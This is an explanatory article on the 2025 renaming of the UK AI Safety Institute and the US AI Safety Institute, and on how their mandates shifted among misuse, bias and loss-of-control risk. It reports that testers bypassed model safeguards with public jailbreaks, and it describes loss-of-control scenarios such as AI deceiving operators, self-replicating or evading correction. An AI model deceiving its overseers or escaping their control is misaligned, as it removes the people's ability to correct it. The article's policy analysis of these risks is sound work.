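# The 2025 renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes and the change in their mandates

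## The two institutes before 2025

The UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute are government bodies that test the most capable AI models and study their risks. Both date from November 2023. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2025 each government renamed its institute, which raised the question of how far the institutes' mandates had moved from reducing risk towards security and national competitiveness. The answer depends on their original mandates, neither of which was limited to safety.

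### Models, tests and risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2024 these included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that launched the UK institute, acknowledged that the term is contested. It also let the institute examine narrow systems, which do a single task, if they had a high potential for harm.

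An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four methods. In the simplest, testers ask the model questions, usually have a second model grade the answers, and have a person check the grading. In an agent task, they give the model software tools and a goal, and it works step by step until it succeeds or runs out of steps. A scientist may also watch the model work to learn its strengths and weaknesses. Red-teamers attack the safeguards by looking for a "jailbreak", an input that gets the model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. Pre-deployment testing is any of this work done before the developer releases the model.

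A poor score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a good one, because testers may have underrated the model by prompting it badly or giving it the wrong tools. The UK government listed this "evaluation-capability gap" among the institute's research topics from the beginning.

Such tests look for different kinds of harm, and a mandate can keep one kind and drop another. Misuse risk is harm done by people who use AI deliberately, for example to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Loss-of-control risk is the harm that would come from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that people cannot easily correct. It can occur without a malicious user, and the abilities that might lead to it include deceiving human operators and self-replicating without help. Societal harms, such as bias, discrimination and misinformation, can arise from everyday use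 of a system that works much as its makers expected.

In 2023 the evidence was stronger for some of these risks than for others. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote in her foreword to the launch paper that some risks from AI were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising".

In the launch paper, the government also defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage, steal or leak them. By those definitions, a terrorist using a chatbot is a safety problem, and a thief copying the chatbot's code is a security problem. Both were in scope, but AI security as defined in 2023 was a much smaller subject than AI safety.

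### From taskforce to institute in London

The UK institute began as a taskforce, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced with his technology secretary in April 2023. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. On 26 October Sunak announced that the UK would have an AI Safety Institute, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee a week later in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

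The timing served the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park at the start of November. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's third progress report, 28 countries signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration and agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The US and China were among them. The government launched the institute on 2 November, the last day of the summit, which put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, stayed on as chair of the institute.

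The institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. Its two other jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities, stayed with policy officials in DSIT, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The government thus separated the people who tested AI from the people who promoted it, though not completely, because ministers also expected the institute to make the UK a global hub for safety research and, by making advanced AI safer, to "pave the way for increased adoption" at home.

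The institute's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unforeseen advances in AI. Its initial functions were to run evaluations, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Its early evaluations would cover the three risks above (misuse, societal harms and loss of control) and the strength of the safeguards and cybersecurity around a model.

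The entry on societal harms ranged from psychological effects and privacy breaches to biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in democratic institutions. Possible research projects included methods for finding bias in training data and for reducing the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. The institute also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

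The UK government also argued that only governments could run evaluations that touch on national security, because these need very sensitive knowledge, and it told the institute to draw on experts from defence and intelligence. The need for such knowledge is one of the stronger arguments for having a state body do the work, since a university or a charity cannot easily test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

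### An institute inside NIST

The US institute came out of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a presidential directive to federal agencies that doesn't need a vote in Congress. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, to set out procedures for red-teaming, and to start work on measuring dangerous capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

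He also told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to collect information from developers of the largest models. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the results of their red-teaming. Until the department set its own threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's definition of the models at issue covered both misuse and loss of control. It included models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber-attacks, or evade human control through deception.

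Two days after the signing, with Vice President Kamala Harris in Britain for the Bletchley summit, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) made the institute public. Its first job was to turn NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, into concrete guidelines, benchmarks and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Its second was to write technical guidance for regulators, with a heavy emphasis on societal harms, covering algorithmic discrimination, watermarks on AI-generated content, transparency and privacy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) added the tasks of developing standards for testing models and providing test environments where researchers could examine emerging risks. NIST also sought members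 for a consortium of outside organisations, which it described as a core element of the institute (NIST, 2023).

The UK institute was mostly a research laboratory inside a ministry. The US institute, which was part of a standards agency, mostly wrote standards and guidance and used testing as one of its tools. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly the US institute's first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

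Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as a second international AI summit opened in Seoul. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions and communities working on AI safety. It set out to fix technical problems, such as the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and immature testing methods. In that summary, NIST named no particular harm and did not mention discrimination or watermarking, which had been prominent six months earlier. These omissions are weak evidence of a change of direction, since a one-page summary of general goals leaves out a great deal, and the institute was still working on AI-generated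 content that autumn.

### Access by consent

Neither institute could approve a model or block its release. The UK government stated in its launch paper that its institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The US institute wrote guidance that regulators might use. Companies covered by the reporting duty in Biden's order had to inform the government but did not need its permission to release a model. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

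The institutes could not compel developers to hand over models for testing. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the UK access to their latest models ahead of release. *Safety first?*, a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, classes this as a voluntary commitment. The US institute followed on 29 August 2024 with voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release and do joint research with the company on evaluating and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements together with its UK counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements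 were not legally binding.

Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument from May 2024 that evaluations are useful for exploring what a model can do but are not sufficient by themselves, and that a body that can test only with a company's agreement depends on that company. It was also unclear how much access testers had. Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes that disclosure and guesses that the testers had only shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. This is weak evidence, but outsiders had no better way to find out.

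The arrangement was meant to improve decisions by providing better information. The UK government expected evaluations to give early warning of the most worrying risks. At that time, the companies that built frontier models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody else could verify the results.

### Two joint tests

The two institutes published the first results of their cooperation on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. The second set, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, followed on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. In both cases the institutes had given their findings to the developer before the model's release. The testing was joint only in a loose sense. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the Claude exercise as parallel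 testing, and each institute ran its own tests and reported its own scores.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks, share solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
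| UK: software engineering tasks, success rate | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks, success rate | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Judging by these numbers, neither model was a major advance. The clearest improvement came in the US cyber test, where o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, where only the US institute published results, both models did about as well as their rivals on multiple-choice research questions. Claude scored well below human experts on most of these questions, but it sometimes beat them when testers gave it bioinformatics software. The most clear-cut result was that Claude's safeguards could be bypassed with publicly available jailbreaks. The US institute did this in most cases, and the UK institute found that testers could routinely do the same.

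NIST called the findings preliminary, with good reason. The institutes had little time, and the o1 version they received used software tools so badly that testers had to build workarounds. The baselines also shifted. Claude scored 57% on the machine-learning test in November, but the best comparison score on that test in December was 49%, even though the upgraded Claude was among the comparison models for o1. Either the set-up had changed or the US institute did not run Claude on the test again.

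The institutes' pre-deployment testing had a strong security focus before either of them changed its name. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and, for Claude, safeguards, which mostly concern misuse. The tests of AI development also relate to loss of control, because the UK launch paper had put the use of AI to build more powerful AI under that heading. The institutes reported no tests of bias, discrimination or manipulation in either exercise. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped the US institute test o1.

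### The international network

Raimondo had announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that the new institutes would form a network, with the Seoul Statement of Intent as its founding document. Italy and Germany had signed the statement and looked like possible members, but Kenya took the final place in the first group, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains. The network first met in San Francisco in November, with the United States as its first chair. NIST's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists the ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

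Much of the agenda concerned societal harms. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. The main worries were fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery. The US institute released final guidance on the subject. Experts from the US, UK and Singaporean institutes also led a trial of joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, several languages and the tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which could make it harder for one country to accept another's tests.

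Raimondo told the meeting, as TIME reported, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people." Her institute had no power to stop such a release. At the same event, she and the State Department announced a US taskforce, led by the institute, to test AI models for national security risks. Its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. Its official purposes included maintaining "American leadership in AI development" and keeping adversaries from misusing American technology. The Biden administration set out these purposes two months before it left office, so competitiveness was already part of the US institute's work before Trump returned.

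The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the institute's note on its *Fourth progress report*. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023).

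## What the UK government said it was changing

The UK government explained its institute's new name in four texts over ten days. On 14 February 2025, DSIT issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The same day, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. DSIT published his speech as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

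### Four versions of one announcement

DSIT told the press about a "revitalised" institute and a "reset". It wrote that national security and protection from crime "will become" founding principles of the UK's approach to AI. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that they "will continue to be" a driving principle.

The wording on bias changed in the same way. DSIT wrote in the press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which reads like a decision about the future. In the written statement, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" those subjects and that the new name better reflected the priorities it had always had. The press release also quoted his assurance that the institute's work "won't change", which is compatible with the exclusion of bias only if the institute had not been working on bias.

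The government was also unclear about whether the institute's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, was new. In the press release, the speech and the written statement, it said the institute would work with the laboratory. Kyle wrote in his letter to Onwurah that the two already "collaborate closely". The partnership was probably under way before he announced it.

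A department that wants news coverage has a reason to stress what is new, while a minister writing to the MPs who scrutinise him has a reason to stress continuity, so the difference in emphasis need not be dishonest. But it lets readers find support for either account.

Compared with the founding mandate of November 2023, the changes were these:

| Subject | Founding mandate | Texts of February 2025 | Result |
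|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Part of one of four early evaluation areas | Outside the institute's focus; left to other DSIT programmes | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | No mention | Outside the institute's focus | Nothing to drop |
| Disinformation, privacy, psychological harm | Among the risks to evaluate | No mention | Unclear |
| Publication of findings | Work available to the world, where safe | Some test results for allies only | Narrowed |
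| Fraud and child sexual abuse imagery | No mention, though cyber-crime was in scope | New criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Added |
| Defence and intelligence | General use of their expertise | Named partners, including the defence laboratory | Kept, in more detail |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks | In scope | In scope | Kept |
| Loss of control | One of four early evaluation areas | Absent from the press release, present in the other three texts | Kept |
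| Power to block a model's release | None | None | Kept |

The new name is a poor guide to the institute's scope. Kyle used "security" to cover weapons, fraud and even AI that escapes human control, and did not define the word in any of the four texts. Nearly everything on his list counts as AI safety under the government's 2023 definitions.

### Bias, free speech and the silences

A DSIT spokesperson told UKTN (2025), a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". Older documents contradict the claim about bias. When the UK government launched the institute, it promised to explore "all the risks", giving bias and misinformation as its first examples. The AI Safety Institute's published approach to evaluations listed societal impacts as one of three key risk areas. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*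 (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects.

The spokesperson's claim is stronger if a "priority" means something the institute tested before a model's release, because its joint results with the US institute had contained nothing on bias. The institute's mandate had been broader than that testing, and the renaming brought the mandate and the testing closer together.

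Freedom of speech is an odder case, because the 2023 paper gave the institute no work on it. The closest subjects it covered were large-scale disinformation and damage to trust in democratic institutions. Kyle may have meant those, or he may only have wanted to reassure people who suspected the institute of policing opinion. He didn't mention disinformation in any of the four texts, so it was unclear whether the institute could still study it.

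Edits to the institute's website are better evidence of a wider retreat from societal harms. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes Politico's reporting on the edits. The institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, and had removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. It had also stopped giving public accountability as a reason for its evaluations and now wrote about keeping the public safe and secure.

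Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected most fully to dropping the bias work. In Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he welcomes action on criminal misuse but says he is "deeply concerned" that the government has explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He also says AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still need study, and asks who will deal with these harms if the institute doesn't. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* adds his warning that inaction could turn the public against AI. He thought scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK showed this.

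Kyle answered part of the question ten days later in a letter to Onwurah. He said other parts of DSIT would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to remedy bias and discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI systems are safe and responsible to adopt. Neither programme, as he described it, involves testing frontier models for bias. Judging by the texts, Birtwistle was right, because the government still had a policy on bias but had assigned nobody to look for it in the most capable models.

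Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told UKTN that it was "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of AI safety. He was particularly worried that the government would stop looking at the data companies use to train their models. That loss is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 paper had listed methods for finding bias in training data only as a possible project.

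Kyle and Birtwistle both cited the 2025 edition of the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Birtwistle cited its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm. Kyle cited its warning that risks might come from the models themselves, and he conceded that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks". The government therefore dropped a well-documented harm and kept one it admitted it understood poorly. That is a reasonable choice if severity matters more than certainty, or if other bodies can study bias while few can test for loss of control. Kyle explicitly argued that severity mattered, but he only implied the point about other bodies through his list of programmes.

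### Crime, weapons and secrecy

The clearest addition is the criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on fraud, child sexual abuse imagery and other crime. In Munich, Kyle described thieves who had used AI-generated likenesses to impersonate bank officials on a live video call and stolen $25 million. He also said that reports of AI-generated abuse imagery to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, had quadrupled in a year. The government had already announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce those images.

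These crimes already happen, often with tools that are probably far from the frontier, whereas the founding mission was about rapid and unexpected advances. The team still fits the old scope, which included harmful narrow systems, but a reader of the 2023 paper would not have expected it to be the first new team under a new name.

Some observers therefore thought the mandate had grown. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) describes a "broadened role", and an OECD analyst used similar language in a 2026 database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*. Birtwistle thought it had shrunk. Both views had some basis, because the government added crime to the remit and removed bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* concludes that the institute would now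 be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, but this is less well supported, because DSIT had put chemical and biological weapons first on its list.

To justify the attention to weapons, Kyle cited the institute's own research. He told the conference that in 2024 AI models had, for the first time, performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers had been able to get around the safeguards of every model they tried. The joint tests of late 2024 support the claim about safeguards but give less support to the claim about PhD-level performance. That performance depends heavily on which questions are asked, and answering questions falls far short of making a weapon.

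The defence laboratory's involvement drew a different complaint, which didn't mention bias. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies AI's effects on society, took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that frontier models are themselves a security weakness, because attackers can exploit them and extract sensitive training data.

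Kyle's speech doesn't support Khlaaf's reading of the partnership. He gave the laboratory and the institute the job of assessing "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning research skills useful for both civilian work and making weapons. Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent is different from using that model in the military. Khlaaf also warned against superficial tests that would clear a system before it is ready, and nothing Kyle said in Munich rules out such tests.

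A change that drew less comment was a limit on public discussion of test results. Kyle had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", though open-source models had been in scope since 2023. He added that the government could not discuss the results publicly and would share them with allies. In its founding paper, the UK government had wanted "publicly accountable evaluations", with findings open to the world where it was safe to share them. The removal of the mention of public accountability from the website is consistent with this change. Kyle's restriction may not cover all the institute's work, and the institute has continued to publish some results.

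### Risks from the models themselves

DSIT left loss of control out of the press release, and reporters who relied on the release inferred that the institute was moving away from that risk. In an article published at 12:01 a.m. London time, before Kyle spoke, Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with "AI running amok". MLex, also at 12:01, reported a move beyond the more existential risks.

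In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, took the institute's new focus to be harms with a clear perpetrator. It pointed out that security usually implies an adversary, whereas safety also covers things that are faulty in themselves, such as a badly built aircraft. It argued that looking only at misuse is like worrying only about the pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane.

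In Munich, Kyle had also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. Losing control of advanced systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that would match people across most intellectual work), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", he said. The letter and the written statement were milder. They contain the warning from Bengio's report but neither of those phrases. Still, he told Parliament that the government could not ignore such risks and that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Transformer reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said the institute continued to take the oversight and control of "AGI-like systems" seriously.

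The critics were therefore wrong that the institute had dropped loss of control, though DSIT had given them good reason to think so. Part of the Center for AI Policy's argument still holds. The group was concerned about AI that malfunctions in a power grid or water system without any intent, and Kyle did not task the institute with checking that kind of reliability.

A later account by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, fits the speech better than the press release. In *Reflections on AISI*, published on naml.us in 2026, he wrote that he had divided his time among most of its research teams with a focus on catastrophic risk, and that the institute worked on keeping AI under control. He planned to stay on as an adviser and was looking for someone to take his job, so he had reasons to describe the institute favourably. But the research he lists is specific, and an institute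 that had given up on loss of control would have had little reason to do it.

### Growth and the agreement with Anthropic

The title of the press release mentions both growth and the Plan for Change, the Labour government's list of measurable goals for the parliament. Kyle said the renaming would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". Before the announcement, he had told Axios (2025) that the UK needed to "supercharge, not suppress" AI.

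Kyle argued in Munich that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so research into serious risks speeds adoption, which brings growth. The Sunak government had made the same argument. Kyle talked about growth far more, but he did not tell the institute to promote AI in any of the four texts. It was still supposed to help the economy by identifying dangers.

The two governments came closer to a competitiveness aim in a later technology agreement, which the White House published as a memorandum of understanding. The agreement gave the UK institute and CAISI a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation", in a list that also included AI exports and the adoption of AI technology led by the two countries.

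Kyle also assured his Munich audience that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access", which had always been true. The previous weekend, according to Transformer, he had told The Times that the government intended to make the companies' voluntary agreements mandatory. The two statements are consistent, because a law could require companies to submit models for testing without restricting their access to the market. But he mentioned no such law in any of the four texts, a strange omission if he wanted to show that the government took the risks seriously.

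DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. DSIT's new Sovereign AI unit had produced it, and Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it on 13 February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans to explore how AI could improve online public services and to work together on scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups. Anthropic would contribute its Economic Index, a dataset on how people use its models. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves later purchasing decisions open. Meyer noted that it was not exclusive and that nobody had mentioned money.

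Under the memorandum, the institute would also continue its joint research with Anthropic on capabilities and security risks, in order to "enable the significant AI opportunities". In 2023 the government had largely kept the testing of AI separate from its promotion, but the memorandum, which one minister signed, covered both Anthropic's prospects in the public sector and the testing of its models. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the institute had run pre-deployment tests on Claude only a few months before. According to Anthropic's announcement, DSIT later chose the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work.

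Khlaaf's strongest point was her call for independent evaluation that is "insulated from industry partnerships", but the memorandum offers no such insulation. The institute already depended on Anthropic's consent for access, and its parent department now also had reasons to want the company as a partner. These incentives are a concern, but they don't show that the institute was lenient with Claude, whose weak safeguards it had reported before the deal.

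### How much an official text can prove

Official texts are good evidence of what a minister ordered and what he was prepared to defend. Kyle set up a team, told the institute to test models from any country and ruled out a subject, and outsiders can check each of these. The texts are much weaker evidence of how the institute divides its people and money, and they cannot show whether it is true that its work "won't change".

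Kyle risked little by promising continuity or praising growth, so those passages deserve less weight than the ones on bias and loss of control. Ruling out a focus on bias brought criticism within hours, so he presumably meant it. He also warned about loss of control at an awkward time. Three days earlier the US vice president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris AI summit, and Kyle himself had opened in Munich by rejecting "doomsayers". The warning therefore suggests that he was not only trying to please Washington.

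The most favourable reading of the renaming came from Transformer, which argued that the UK was refocusing on catastrophic and existential risks, though the new name was primarily an attempt to "suck up to Trump". On this view, tying bias to catastrophic risk had given Republicans a reason to reject safety policy altogether. The exclusion of bias and the Munich speech both fit that account. The new team does not, because fraud and abuse imagery are grave crimes but not catastrophes of the kind Transformer meant, and Kyle announced no extra team or money for loss of control. The texts suggest that the government kept catastrophic risk in the mandate and removed some competing topics. They can't confirm the motive, because ministers would not have stated it in a press release.

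Other commentators wanted the government to move much further away from safety. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti, of the think tank the Center for Data Innovation, called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. She agreed with DSIT that the existing institute had always been mainly about extreme risks. Her proposal shows what an institute with a real growth mandate would have looked like, but Kyle did not adopt it.

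The institute's mission statement also changed. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* page had the founding line about minimising surprise, while its *AISI Team* page had a different one, about giving governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems". According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, the aim is now to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", wording that drops "safety" without adding "security".

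## What the US Commerce Department said it was changing

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that he planned to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kyle had explained the British change in four texts, but Lutnick used only one, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which has a short introduction, a quotation from him and a list of six tasks. The full title describes CAISI as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

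In the quotation, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. This poorly describes the institute he was renaming, which could not regulate anyone. Trump had also already rescinded the reporting duty in Biden's executive order. Lutnick gave no example of censorship, but he may have meant the institute's work on synthetic content.

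According to Fortune (2025), Lutnick praised NIST at his confirmation hearing early that year and said its scientists "understand AI technology". In a June summary for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) repeated that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government and would stay within NIST, but left out his remark about censorship.

### The six tasks beside the 2024 vision

Raimondo's May 2024 strategic vision was the institute's last general statement of aims under its old name. Some of the tasks Lutnick set most closely match work the institute took on later in 2024.

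| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Closest match in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems | Good practice in AI safety | Narrowed |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
| Evaluations of national security risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Better testing of frontier AI, with no list of harms | Narrowed |
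| Assessments of US and adversary AI, foreign adoption and international competition | None | New |
| Tests of adversaries' AI for security flaws and foreign influence | None | New |
| Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The testing taskforce of November 2024 | Kept |
| Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and US dominance of standards | None; the institute led a network on AI safety | New |
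| No mention | The science of AI safety as a goal | Gone |
| No mention | Support for institutions and communities working on AI safety | Gone |

The voluntary agreements changed least. Lutnick extended them to "evaluators", outside organisations that test models, but access to a model still required its developer's consent.

Lutnick wanted guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", a narrower subject than the good practice in AI safety that Raimondo had wanted to spread. Like Kyle, he did not define "security", but the security of an AI system ordinarily means its protection against attack.

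Lutnick also narrowed the evaluations, telling CAISI to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had also listed radiological and nuclear weapons. Their absence from Lutnick's list may not mean much, because "such as" leaves the list open and a body doing unclassified work is poorly suited to testing for nuclear secrets.

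The tests of foreign systems have two purposes. One is to find backdoors (hidden ways into a system, or hidden triggers that change its behaviour), which is ordinary security work. The other is to measure "the state of international AI competition", which means learning who is ahead, not testing for danger. The Biden administration had given its testing taskforce the aim of maintaining American leadership, but it had not told the institute to measure who was ahead.

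Lutnick's instruction on foreign regulation departed furthest from the institute's earlier work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* listed it as a new international focus alongside continued work on guidance and testing. Raimondo had also wanted the US to shape AI rules abroad. In a May 2024 Commerce Department release, she said "Safety fosters innovation" and wanted the rules to come from societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust. But she saw the rules as useful, while Lutnick mainly saw them as a burden on American companies.

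It is also a strange job for people whose main asset is others' trust in their measurements. If CAISI reports that an American model is safe enough, a foreign regulator can reasonably ask whether the report is a test result or advocacy, and Lutnick's statement does not address this concern.

### Loss of control

The statement does not mention loss-of-control risk. The nearest phrase is "covert, malicious behavior", but Lutnick applied it to adversaries' AI systems and to threats such as backdoors. The task of assessing those systems would not cover an American model that deceived its own developer. CAISI could study such a model under its general evaluation task if it counted deception as a demonstrable risk to national security.

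Testers can already check whether a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance whether a future model would resist correction. A literal reading of "demonstrable" would therefore make resistance to correction a lower priority. Under a looser reading, it would qualify as soon as testers caught a model misbehaving in an experiment.

The omission of loss of control would be stronger evidence of a change if the 2024 vision had mentioned it, but NIST's summary of that document listed no particular harms. However, Biden's order had covered models that might evade human control through deception, and the institute inherited part of that work. The three harms Lutnick named all concern misuse, and nothing in his text resembles Kyle's warning in Munich.

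### New wording for NIST's partners

NIST had begun to remove safety terms before Lutnick's announcement. By March 2025 it had sent a revised agreement to the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, through which the institute worked with outside scientists. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, the new agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling AI-generated content.

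NIST replaced them with a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position". The phrase about bias follows Trump's January executive order on AI, in which he called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

One researcher, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, told WIRED that algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics might now go unchecked. Another asked what it even meant for humans to flourish. Stella Biderman runs Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the institute. She thought the changes came more or less directly from the White House, and said she wasn't surprised that the institute had to rewrite the plan "to continue to exist".

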